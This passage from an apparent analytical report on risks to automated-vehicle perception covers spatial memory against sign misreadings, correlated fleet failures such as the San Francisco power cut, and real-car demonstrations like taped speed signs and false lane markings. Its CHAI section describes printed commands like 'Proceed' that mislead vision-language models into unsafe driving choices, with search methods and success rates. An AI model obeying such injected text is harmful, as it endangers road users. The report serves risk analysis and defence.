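The formulas apply equally to errors that nobody intended. Suppose a car approaches an ordinary sign over five segments and has an independent 10% chance of missing it in each one. With spatial memory, it misses the sign altogether only once in 100,000 approaches. If something keeps the miss rate at 95% in every segment, the car misses the sign in 77% of approaches. The miss rate per segment is 9.5 times as high, but the car misses the sign altogether more than 77,000 times as often.

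The next table compares spatial memory with the majority vote that Lu and colleagues suggested, again for five independent segments.

| Error rate per segment | Wrong under a majority vote | Real sign missed, with memory | False sign shown, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.1% | 97% |
| 70% | 84% | 17% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 77% | Almost 100% |

A vote treats missed signs and false detections alike. Memory nearly eliminates brief misses, but a brief false detection can stay on the display until the car has passed the spot. A designer who worries more about missed stop signs than false ones might accept that trade-off if false detections are already very rare.

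The figure of one in 100,000 holds only if errors in different segments are independent, and many natural errors are not. A worn sign is worn in every frame, and a branch that hides a sign from 40 metres may still hide it from 20. Suppose that 1% of signs are so worn that the car never detects them, and it misses the rest in about 9% of segments at random. The average miss rate per segment is still 10%, but the car now misses 1% of signs in every segment. That is a thousand times as many as the formula predicts, and nearly all of them are the worn ones.

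This suggests that the errors in Thatcham's road test mostly had lasting causes. For a car with spatial memory to miss 9.7% of signs through independent errors, the BMW's error rate at changes of limit, it would have to miss them in about 63% of segments. A camera that bad seems unlikely in a car that displays the right limit over 98% of the distance. Hidden signs, unfamiliar designs and wrong maps are more plausible causes, and none of them goes away when the car looks again. (It isn't known whether the BMW has spatial memory, and some of its errors were wrong limits rather than missed ones.)

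Based on what they saw in the laboratory, Lu and colleagues recommended taking several pictures in the same setting to tell natural errors from adversarial ones, because the detector's natural errors are "quite random while adversarial effects are quite consistent". This works for errors caused by camera noise, but it would misidentify a faded sign as an attack, since the detector would fail on it consistently too.

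Independence between segments is doubtful for attacks as well. If a sticker works at 20 metres, it probably works at 19. If an attack works either in all five segments or in none, a 50% success rate per segment is also 50% for the whole approach, both for hiding a sign and for making a false one appear. With positive correlation between segments, the true rate lies between this 50% and the formulas' results, which are 3.1% for a hidden sign and 96.9% for a false one.

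Because a car's memory of earlier frames corrects so many brief misses, a detector's error rate per frame is weak evidence that cars already cope with many missed signs. Ford and colleagues link errors on noisy images to errors caused by small, deliberate changes, but they study single images, so their work doesn't show how long either kind of error lasts on the road.

### A sign detected too late

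Memory helps only if the car detects the sign early enough. In the rooftop tests, a stop sign counted as correctly read if it appeared on the display at any time before the car passed it. That criterion is reasonable at 5 mph, but a car at 35 mph that first detects a stop sign 10 metres away can't stop at the line, however long it keeps the sign in memory. A detection that late is still early enough for a new speed limit.

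An earlier study with the same lead author, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), tested attacks on a complete driving system in simulation. The researchers filmed printed stop signs from the driving lane at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four object detectors found the signs in each of nine distance ranges. A simulated car then approached a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph while the researchers removed detections at random to match the measured rates. The rest of the system tracked the sign, planned the drive and operated the brakes.

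None of the earlier attacks made the car cross the stop line at any speed at which it stopped for an unaltered sign. The most effective, RP2 against an older version of YOLO, had hidden the sign from the detector in 71.2% of frames on average. But in five of the nine distance ranges, all beyond 20 metres, this detector never found the unaltered sign either. In the other four ranges, RP2 hid the sign in only about 35% of frames. Much of the attack's apparent success therefore came from errors the detector would have made anyway. Attributing those errors to the attack is the same kind of double counting that the natural rate p₀ is meant to remove from the risk equation.

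The researchers then redesigned the attacks, first by changing how often the search used each size of sign. A sign looks twice as large at half the distance, so a car at a steady speed takes twice as many pictures between 40 and 20 metres as between 20 and 10. More exactly, the number of pictures in which the sign has width w is proportional to 1/w². Earlier attacks had weighted all sizes equally, which gave too little weight to the small, distant views that make up most of an approach. The researchers also left out distances at which detection comes too late to matter, and those at which the detector rarely finds even an unaltered sign.

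The table gives the results for FTE against YOLO v5 as the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

| Distance | Unaltered sign | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 to 15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15 to 20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20 to 25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25 to 30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30 to 35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |

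For a stop sign, an error needs to last only until the car is too close to stop. At 35 mph, the simulated car needed about 20 metres to stop. The original attack never made it cross the line, but the redesigned attack did in all ten runs, although the average success rate over all distances had risen only from 41.0% to 62.3%. The detector still found the sign in every frame between 5 and 10 metres, so the formula for hiding attacks gives the redesigned attack a success rate of zero. Treating each distance range as a segment and multiplying only the rates beyond 20 metres gives 93%, which is much closer to the simulation result.

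The attacks worked less often on slower cars, which can detect a sign later and still stop in time. At 25 mph, the redesigned FTE attack on YOLO v5 made the car cross the line in only 10% of runs, and reaching that rate required a further change to the pattern. Averaged over the attacks and speeds tested, the redesign raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points.

How hard the car brakes also affects whether an attack succeeds. At 35 mph, a car needs about 36 metres to stop with a gentle deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared, and about 20 metres with a harder one of 6. With one tracker setting, the original FTE attack caused violations in half of the runs with gentle braking and in none with hard braking. Across six combinations of tracker and braking settings, the average violation rate was 18% for the original attack and 98% for the redesigned one. The finding that earlier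 attacks never caused a violation therefore holds only for the main set of parameters.

These simulations have their own limits. The tracker dropped a sign once it had gone undetected for a set number of frames, so the simulated car lacked the spatial memory found in the roof tests. The simulations also drew misses at random within each range, which assumes that successive frames are independent. The redesigned attacks were tested only on the detectors they were designed for. An attacker who knows only that the target is a recent family car would have to rely on the attack transferring to an unknown detector, which mostly failed in the roof tests.

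Natural obstructions can also delay detection until it is too late to stop. A hedge that hides a stop sign until the last 15 metres has roughly the same effect on a fast car as the redesigned attack, and a test that checks only whether the sign eventually appears on the display would record no error in either case.

### Brief and lasting faults near other vehicles

A missed stop sign leads to a crash only if the car also fails to avoid crossing traffic. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) studied that second failure by inserting faults into a simulated driverless car's perception. The car had to find a gap in a line of five vehicles that had right of way on a one-way street. The faults included missing a vehicle, inventing one, seeing vehicles in the wrong direction and receiving information late. The study included 8,695 simulations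 without added faults and 9,661 with them.

Missing a vehicle was the most dangerous fault. It multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, compared with 2.2 for an invented vehicle. (The odds are the probability of a collision divided by the probability of none. Collisions were rare here, so the two are nearly the same.)

The study also compared brief and lasting faults, with fault probabilities from 1% to 50%. For brief faults, the simulation made a new random draw about every 15 milliseconds. For lasting faults, it drew once at the start of the run, and any fault stayed until the end. At a probability of 10%, a car with brief faults perceived something wrongly about a tenth of the time in every run. With lasting faults, one run in ten was faulty throughout and the rest had no faults, so the average amount of faulty perception was the same.

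The lasting faults multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.9, and the brief ones by 2.3. Averaged over the five probabilities, only about 18% of the runs in the lasting group contained a fault, so the collision risk in those runs must have been much higher than the group's average. Estimating roughly from the published odds, 15 to 20% of the runs with a lasting fault ended in a collision, compared with about 1% of runs without added faults.

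This supports the idea that a car can recover from brief errors, though it doesn't show that brief errors are harmless. The comparison pools all types of fault, and the car's control software was deliberately simple. With brief and lasting faults combined, fault probabilities of 1% and 5% made no detectable difference to the odds of a collision, while a probability of 50% multiplied the odds by 8.5.

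The odds of a collision also depended heavily on which vehicle the fault affected. Missing or inventing the first vehicle in the line multiplied the odds by 6.1, and the second by 5.0. With the third, the odds fell to about a quarter of normal. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this to the particular speeds and positions in their scenario. An attacker who could choose the vehicle would avoid the third, whereas a natural fault may affect any of them, including ones where it happens to do no harm.

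Popov and colleagues found a similar dependence on circumstances in their model of road hazards. Raising the probability of a perception failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 visibly increased the probability of an accident. When they let perception fail in only one type of braking situation, the accidents were either all serious or all minor, depending on the situation.

An attack differs from both the brief and the lasting faults in these simulations because it begins at a particular place. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) describes a way to simulate this, in which each fault has a target, a size, a starting condition and a duration. To imitate a pattern on the back of the vehicle in front, the simulation changes the perceived distance to that vehicle once it is less than 80 metres away. To imitate a pattern on the road,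 it changes the perceived curve of the lane by 3% when the car drives over the patch. Such a fault may be present for only a small part of a journey, so it hardly affects the average error rate, but it occurs every time a car reaches that place.

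## How one cause can make many vehicles fail together

A pattern that misleads one car will probably mislead others of the same model. Because these errors share a cause, they occur together more often than independent errors would, and are called correlated failures. People who worry about attacks often point to correlated failures, but fog, a faulty software update or a power cut can also cause them.

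### How failures spread

One altered sign can affect every car that passes it. In the rooftop tests, each combination of car and sticker gave the same result in all three runs. If that holds on the road, a sticker with a 10% chance of fooling a certain model will fool nearly all or nearly none of 1,000 cars of that model, rather than about 100. These failures happen one after another, though, so repairing the sign after the first crash prevents the rest. A faded sign or an overgrown hedge can affect passing traffic in the same way.

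Someone can also copy one pattern to many places, so that cars fail in different parts of a city on the same evening. Designing the pattern may take an expert, but anyone can print it. But putting up 50 copies takes about as much work as covering 50 signs with bags, so the subtle attack has no advantage over crude interference in this respect. The natural equivalent is a kind of sign that the software reads badly wherever it stands, such as the LED signs that the Tesla in Thatcham's test had trouble reading.

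Many cars may run the same model or software version, so whatever misleads one car can mislead the others, although sharing software doesn't cause an error by itself. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost its whole fleet after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Most of the recalled cars had presumably never encountered such a closure, but they shared the weakness. The failure of a shared service, such as a data connection or a remote help desk, can stop cars more directly, because they all lose it at the same moment.

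### What correlation does to the number of failures

In the formulas below, N is the number of vehicles, not sign encounters, and p is the probability that any one vehicle fails on a given day. The expected number of failures is Np, whether or not the failures are correlated. Correlation affects the variance, which measures how widely the number varies around that mean:

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

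Here ρ is the correlation between any two vehicles. It is 0 if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails, and 1 if they always fail together or work together. In the formula, each vehicle contributes p(1 − p), plus ρp(1 − p) for each of the N − 1 other vehicles. A large fleet has so many pairs that even a small ρ matters.

In a fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each with a 0.1% chance (p) of failing on a given day, the mean is 10 failures a day. If the failures are independent, the variance is about 10 and the standard deviation about 3. If the correlation between any two vehicles' failures (ρ) is 0.1, the mean stays at 10, but the variance rises to about 10,000 and the standard deviation to about 100. Even a ρ of 0.001 would raise the standard deviation to about 10.

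The number of failures can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 100 around a mean of 10 implies many days with few or no failures and a few days with very many. Very different patterns fit these figures. All three rows of the next table have a mean of 10.

| | Failures on an ordinary day | Failures on a bad day | Frequency of bad days | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | About 10 | None this extreme | – | About 3 |
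| A shared cause stops a tenth of the fleet | 0 | About 1,000 | 1 day in 100 | About 100 |
| A shared cause stops the whole fleet | About 9 | 10,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | About 100 |

The last pattern would be very hard to discover from experience. One day in 10,000 is about once every 27 years. Until that day, the operator would see about nine failures a day, which looks almost the same as the independent pattern.

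If every failure does the same harm, correlation doesn't change the expected total, but it matters when harm grows faster than the number of failures. Suppose that harm grows with the square of the number of failures, because stranded cars obstruct each other and the crews sent to move them. The expected square is the mean squared plus the variance, so correlation raises it from 110 to about 10,100, a factor of 92.

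A fixed capacity to deal with failures has a similar effect. If recovery crews can clear 50 cars a day, independent failures almost never exceed that. When a shared cause stops a tenth of the fleet, crews leave about 950 cars on the road that day, which works out to 9.5 per day over the long run. When a shared cause stops the whole fleet, they leave 9,950, but this happens so rarely that the average is only 1 per day. The number of cars that stop each day has the same mean and standard deviation in both cases, so an operator also needs to know what could stop the cars and how many it would stop.

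Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of failures. For example, ten cars that stop in the same street block only that street, but they might block ten if they stopped in different streets.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but occasionally a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and the delayed cars added to the congestion. A Waymo director later testified that the cars had handled the early part of the power cut without many problems, but that requests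 overloaded the system as the power cut continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

At a January conference before the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company's lawyers refused to disclose the number of stoppages, calling it a trade secret. After a judge rebuked them, the company reported 1,593, according to World Journal's *停電應變失靈 Waymo認車隊停擺1600次*, a Chinese-language newspaper article that relays the San Francisco Chronicle's reporting.

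The figure of 1,593 probably counts stoppages rather than individual cars. SFCTA, the city's transport authority, writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts Waymo's fleet in the whole Bay Area at just over 800. The CPUC defines a "stoppage event" as an automated car stopping when it should be moving, so one car can have several in an evening. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the count covers stoppages of at least two minutes.

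People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. SFCTA says that three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. According to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), the mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire engine at 5:46 p.m., and the company paused its service at 6 p.m. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The harm terms in the risk equation include a delayed ambulance only if they also count what happens to the patient.

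Harm can suddenly grow faster than the number of failures when cars have to wait for human help. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 people at a time were available to help Waymo's cars worldwide. The fleet then had more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 for each helper. Suppose, for illustration, that each request for confirmation takes one minute to answer. The helpers can then handle 70 requests a minute with almost no wait. If requests rise 14% from that level, to 80 a minute, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach a helper, which is a long time for a car stopped at a junction.

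According to Waymo, the cars recognised that the traffic lights were dark, so the failures weren't natural misreadings. They shared two causes outside the cars' perception, the power outage and the company's help desk. CBS News instead reports that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. That would also be a shared cause, but adding help desk staff wouldn't fix it, because they couldn't reach a car without a connection.

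Hundreds of automated cars stopping to ask for help can block a city, even though stopping is a sensible precaution for any one of them. After Waymo's cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes, the legal scholar Smith argued in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition of a "minimal risk condition" should change to set a minimum standard. The term refers to the state that an automated car should reach when it can't complete its trip.

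In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), other specialists also focused on preparing for rare events. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University said regulators should now require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote staff. The article adds that the CPUC and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) were looking into the incident, and that the DMV was drafting rules for remote drivers.

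### Other failures with a shared cause

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan. The police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that the service had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, so roughly a tenth of them may have failed together. If each of 1,000 cars had an independent 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, one failure would be normal and 100 would practically never happen.

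A commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's remote computers, which made the cars stop where they were. It also mentions several rear-end collisions, which are consistent with the police statement if nobody was hurt. A draft national standard completed in June would require automated cars to handle such a loss of communication by themselves.

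The stoppage also took the working cars off the road. Most of Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan were still parked a hundred days later, according to ifeng. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that robotaxis in China were authorised again by late July, after a suspension of several months. If a hundred cars had failed separately over a year, each might have needed only a tow, but when they failed on one evening, passengers lost the whole service for months.

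Regulators can suspend a service after far fewer than a hundred cars make errors. In November 2026, the California DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". The company said the order followed recent encounters with construction zones on one highway, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Regulators may reasonably respond this way to an error that every car could repeat, but this means that someone trying to interrupt a robotaxi service might need to cause only a few alarming errors.

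Storms and crowds can also cause trouble for many cars in the same place. The day after the freeway order became public, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo had paused its service in San Francisco because several cars couldn't get through flooded streets in a storm. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Waymo cars also contributed to gridlock during the city's Independence Day celebrations, and the mayor then asked for state standards for major events and emergencies.

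These cases weaken the argument that correlated failures make attacks a special problem. A vandal with stickers would have to alter signs all over San Francisco to stop as many cars as the power cut did. Operators have to prepare for power cuts and storms anyway, and extra helpers or a better way of pulling over would also be useful in an attack. But an attacker, unlike a storm, can target the road to a hospital. People have already obstructed robotaxis on purpose by simpler means than altering signs.

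### How far an attack spreads between manufacturers

Traffic usually contains cars with different software, which limits how many of them one pattern can fool. Suppose that an attack works either on every car that uses a certain model or on none of them, that each model has the same probability p of being vulnerable, and that the results for different models are independent. The correlation between two cars picked at random is then the chance that they use the same model:

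ρ = Σ mₖ²

where mₖ is the share of cars that use model k. Ten equally common models give a ρ of 0.1, the value in the example of the 10,000 vehicles. If four of the ten manufacturers switch to one shared model, ρ rises to 0.4² + 6 × 0.1², or 0.22. If they all share one model, it is 1.

Using different models doesn't reduce the expected number of misreadings in this calculation. With p at 6.67%, the average success rate in the rooftop tests, an attack has a 50% chance of fooling at least one of ten independent models but almost no chance of fooling them all. If all the cars share one model, the attack has a 6.67% chance of fooling every car and otherwise fools none. A mix of models therefore makes it more likely that some cars fail and much less likely that most do.

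Unlike a natural cause, an attacker who can test patterns beforehand can look for one that works on the most common model. That pattern can affect 10% of the traffic when there are ten equally common models, and 40% when four manufacturers share one.

Hiding attacks that work on one perception system often fail on others, which limits their spread today, but DiffSign's false signs worked on cars from two brands. Cars of different brands can also share equipment. Mobileye, for example, supplies driver assistance cameras to many carmakers, so a weakness in one of its systems may affect cars from several of them.

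Large vision-language models could lead more vehicles to share the same software. These models learn from both pictures and text, and can answer questions about a picture in words. Developers can use the same general-purpose model for a drone, a car or a chatbot. If several manufacturers based their driving software on the same model, a weakness in it could affect all their cars.

### Signs that give written commands

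Because these models can read, they are open to a different kind of attack. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put written instructions such as "Proceed" in view of the camera. People can read the words too, but would normally see no reason to obey them with a pedestrian ahead.

The researchers tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5 8B. For the driving task, they used DriveLM, which shows the model six camera views, asks it questions about the scene and then has it choose an action, such as braking or turning left. The attacker can send pictures to the model and see its answers, but can't see how it works inside.

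The attacker searches for a sign in two stages. First, another language model generates short commands, then generates more based on which ones failed. The second stage tries these commands with different letter and background colours, focusing on the combinations that work best. Each sign has to work on several pictures, because the attacker doesn't know exactly what the camera will capture.

The researchers then tried the signs on street photographs they hadn't used in the search. They also printed signs for a robot car facing another robot vehicle, where the correct answer was to stop and the attacker wanted the car to proceed. The no-attack columns show how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer anyway.

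| Test | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, attack | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

On the photographs, the signs added about 80 percentage points to GPT-4o's rate but only 18 to InternVL's, and InternVL's two figures each have a margin of error of about 15 points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it reads text better. GPT-4o made fewer errors than InternVL without an attack but was more vulnerable in this test, which is further evidence against using a natural error rate to predict resistance to attacks.

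GPT-4o's explanations show that it didn't simply overlook the danger. In one robot test, it identified that moving forward could cause a collision, but took the words "PROCEED ONWARD" to mean that doing so was safe. In another example, it suggested turning left, as the attacker's sign directed, even though a real stop sign was in view.

CHAI doesn't measure transfer between models. It uses "transferability" to mean success on new pictures, and its robot tests used signs designed separately for each model. Still, its results suggest that written commands might transfer well. In driving tests where the attacker wanted the car to proceed, commands in plain colours such as black and white succeeded 66% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 84% when the search also chose the colours. For InternVL the figures were 51% and 55%. Most of the effect thus seems to come from the words, which should mean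 much the same to any model that can read them. A sticker that exploits the internal details of one detector lacks this shared meaning.

A single sign may also work in many places. In a test with a drone choosing a roof to land on, signs designed for one picture misled GPT-4o 84% of the time on that picture but only 48% on new ones. A sign designed for several pictures at once misled it almost as often on new pictures (71%) as on the original ones (73%).

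However, these models may better resist some older attacks. In the same landing task, a conventional adversarial patch covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded only 10% of the time against a third vision-language model, LLaVA, and even one covering 64% succeeded only 40% of the time. Switching from ordinary detectors to vision-language models could therefore reduce one risk while adding another.

Burbano and colleagues tested no production car. They used general-purpose models without special training for driving and scored individual pictures rather than whole approaches to a junction. A real car might also have a separate system that brakes for obstacles whatever the language model recommends. CHAI shows a weakness that cars could share if manufacturers used such models in the same way, but it gives no success rate for cars on the road.

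### How a fleet detects and corrects errors

Cars that share software can also share what they learn. If a camera reads a sign that isn't on the map, the car can compare the reading with older records and with how other drivers behave there before relying on it.

Suppose the map gives a limit of 50 km/h and the camera reads 80. Suppose also that, since the last map update, the limit has risen from 50 to 80 at 1 in 10,000 of the signs the car passes, and that the camera misreads 50 as 80 at 1 in 1,000. Then only about 1 in 11 such readings is correct, so the car should keep to 50 until it has more evidence. If other cars continue to drive at about 50, the limit probably hasn't changed.

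The same comparison can reveal a stop sign that the software misses. People still stop at a subtly altered sign, so a fleet could detect a junction where its software finds no sign but most drivers stop. If a bag covers the sign, people can't see it either, so current traffic gives less warning, but older records would still show that cars used to stop there.

Maps can be wrong, out of date or attacked. Brad Ideas' *Researchers fool an old Tesla into misreading a speed limit sign*, a blog post that defends the use of maps, argues that careful checks would make an attack difficult, though perhaps not for very sophisticated attackers. A car that always trusted its map would also ignore a new 30 km/h sign at roadworks. A designer might therefore let the car obey a lower limit or a new stop sign at once, but require confirmation before it accepts a higher limit or the disappearance of a stop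 sign. This would protect against the more dangerous errors but leave the car open to false stop signs and false low limits.

Even a good comparison takes time. If 1,000 cars a day pass an altered sign, correcting it after a week allows 7,000 encounters, while correcting it after an hour allows about 42. Someone who alters 50 such signs at once causes about 2,100 encounters in that hour. Fast correction therefore reduces A much more for a sign that would otherwise stay altered for weeks than for a coordinated attack that is over in an evening.

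Operators of driverless taxis can make some corrections quickly. Three days after the power cut, Waymo was distributing a fleet-wide update that gave its cars more information about power cuts. By March, according to Wang, it could tell all the cars about a regional power cut, so they no longer had to ask for help at dark signals. The company can also order its cars to pull over, as it did on the evening of the power cut. This stops further errors almost immediately, but it suspends the service, which may be what an attacker wanted.

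Privately owned cars can take much longer to correct, and some may never be corrected. In autumn 2019, the security company McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about altered speed limit signs that misled the camera system in 2016 Teslas. Neither company announced a plan to fix the existing system. Mobileye said more recent versions of its camera handled these cases, but newer cameras don't help drivers who keep the older cars.

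An update corrects only the problems its designers have understood. After Waymo's June recall over construction zones, further encounters in such zones led to the freeway order in November, although the two problems may have had different causes. An update can also introduce a new error into every car at once. A company can limit that danger by installing the new version on 1% of the fleet first, which exposes only 100 cars in a fleet of 10,000 to any mistake in it. The other 9,900 cars then wait for the correction, even if an attack is already under way.

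## What the record of deliberate interference contains

A search up to early October 2026 found no documented attack, meaning a malicious act against vehicle perception on public roads that is recorded in a verifiable source. Researchers have staged many demonstrations, which are attacks meant to show that a method works, not to hurt anyone. Vandals have stopped or damaged robotaxis by simple means. None of the mass failures in San Francisco, Wuhan and elsewhere is reported to have begun with an altered sign.

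| Group | Well-sourced cases found | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by researchers | At least five on commercial systems, and many more in laboratories | A false lane for a Tesla, an altered speed limit sign |
| Crude interference with automated vehicles | Three, plus isolated acts mentioned in passing | Traffic cones on robotaxis |
| Tampering aimed at human drivers | Not counted | Stolen or defaced signs |
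| Malicious attacks on a perception model | None | – |

The five demonstrations are the two in the table, a test with a projected sign, the rooftop tests by Wang and colleagues, and the later tests of DiffSign.

The search covered news reports, published research and individual pages of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. It did not cover the whole database, the crash files that NHTSA publishes, or MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so any of these could contain other cases. The search for vandalism in 2025 and 2026 was not systematic, and there are probably more cases than the table shows.

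People stole and defaced road signs long before cars could read them. A missing stop sign endangers human drivers as well as automated cars.

### A false lane for a Tesla

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Model S 75 with software version 2018.6.1. The researchers, who work for the Chinese technology company Tencent, had hacked the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, and studied how it processes camera images. Their attacks on lane recognition also work on a car that has not been hacked, because they change only the road.

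In this version, one large neural network detects lane lines in the images. Other software discards false detections and adds the remaining lines to a map of the car's surroundings, which the car uses to steer.

The team first tried to hide a lane line. Strong digital noise removed the line from the network's output, but weaker noise made almost no difference. On a real road, patches around the left line made it disappear from the car's display, but the researchers expected a driver to notice even the smallest patches that worked. They concluded that hiding a lane unobtrusively from a moving Tesla would be difficult. They suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

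A network that detects lane lines in poor condition might also detect lines that aren't there, so the researchers tried to create a false one by putting a few small markings on the ground at a junction. With Autosteer on, the car treated the markings as a continuation of its lane line, followed them across the junction and entered the lane for oncoming traffic. As in later tests with road signs, creating a false detection was easier than hiding a real object, though the likely reason here was the network's training rather than spatial memory.

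The researchers describe the lane attack on one car at one junction and don't say how often they repeated the test, so its success rate is unknown. The test does show that a dangerous attack can be simple. The researchers used a much more elaborate method to switch on the windscreen wipers in dry weather, which is a less serious result. They showed the car a series of patterns on a screen and used its responses to improve each new one. The lane attack needed only a few markings, and they describe it as easy to carry out with readily available materials. Someone could copy it without understanding machine learning, although the researchers used their access to the network to develop it.

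Tencent Keen Security Lab also published Tesla's replies. Tesla called the lane test "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes, and should always be ready to do so. A car at 30 mph travels 20 metres in about a second and a half, so a driver at such a junction would have to react quickly. Tesla added that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the report.

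Tesla was less dismissive of the researchers. It told them their report did not qualify for a reward under its programme for reporting security flaws, but praised the time, effort and skill behind it, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called it "solid work", the South China Morning Post reports.

Tesla had already fixed the flaws that let the team into the Autopilot computer, but those fixes wouldn't by themselves change how a car recognises lanes. Tesla's reply mentions no change to lane recognition, and the researchers tested only one version, so their work doesn't show whether later versions would make the same mistake.

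### An altered speed limit sign

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the company's test on 2016 Teslas. The researchers first designed stickers that made a classifier connected to a webcam misread traffic signs. They then tried the stickers against the Mobileye EyeQ3 camera system in a Model S and a Model X, which misread the signs almost immediately. The team removed stickers until only one short piece of tape remained, and the camera still read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph.

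The attack appears to have transferred from a laboratory classifier to an unseen car, which was rare in the rooftop tests, but the camera kept failing after the team had removed most of the pattern. It may simply have been poor at distinguishing similar digits. If so, the laboratory work helped the researchers find the weakness but wasn't necessary to exploit it.

The camera passed the misread limit of 85 mph to a feature that suggests a speed for the adaptive cruise control. The car took that speed as its target and accelerated only after the driver switched on cruise control by tapping a lever twice.

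The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reports that the team tested various alterations 125 times over four days with the Model X. The single piece of tape worked in 25 of 43 tests, or 58%. If the tests were independent, the true success rate for that car could be anywhere from about 43% to 72%. Once the camera had misread the sign, the cruise control adopted the wrong speed every time.

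MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) overstates the result. The target speed was 50 mph too high, but the researchers never let the car reach it. In their video, the driver brakes at about 50 mph, according to The Register. The researchers thought an ordinary driver would probably notice the acceleration too, and that collision avoidance might help. The harm given a successful attack, g, could therefore be low even though s was above one half.

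According to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, Mobileye replied that the altered sign could also make a human driver read 85, and that its system was designed to support human drivers. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company therefore did not consider the test an adversarial attack. If people do misread the sign, the tape is closer to crude interference than to a subtle attack on a network. McAfee says that many people who saw the sign didn't realise anyone had altered it. That doesn't show whether they misread it, because someone who overlooks the tape might read the original number or 85.

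MIT Technology Review reported that Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. Owners could not upgrade these cars to the newer hardware. McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera and could not reproduce the misreading, though it describes this testing as very limited. The newest Teslas of the time no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not seem to read traffic signs.

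It is hard to say how many other cars were vulnerable. The Register reports that more than 40 million vehicles use the EyeQ3, but McAfee seems to give the same number for Mobileye's cameras in general. Many of those cars may only have displayed the wrong limit, since a car doesn't speed up by itself unless its maker has connected sign recognition to the cruise control.

McAfee called its work "highly academic at this time". Steve Povolny, who headed the company's Advanced Threat Research team, told Fortune (2020) that attackers were unlikely to use such a method until truly autonomous vehicles existed. Robotaxis now carry passengers in several cities, so his prediction is no longer very reassuring.

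### Other tests on real cars

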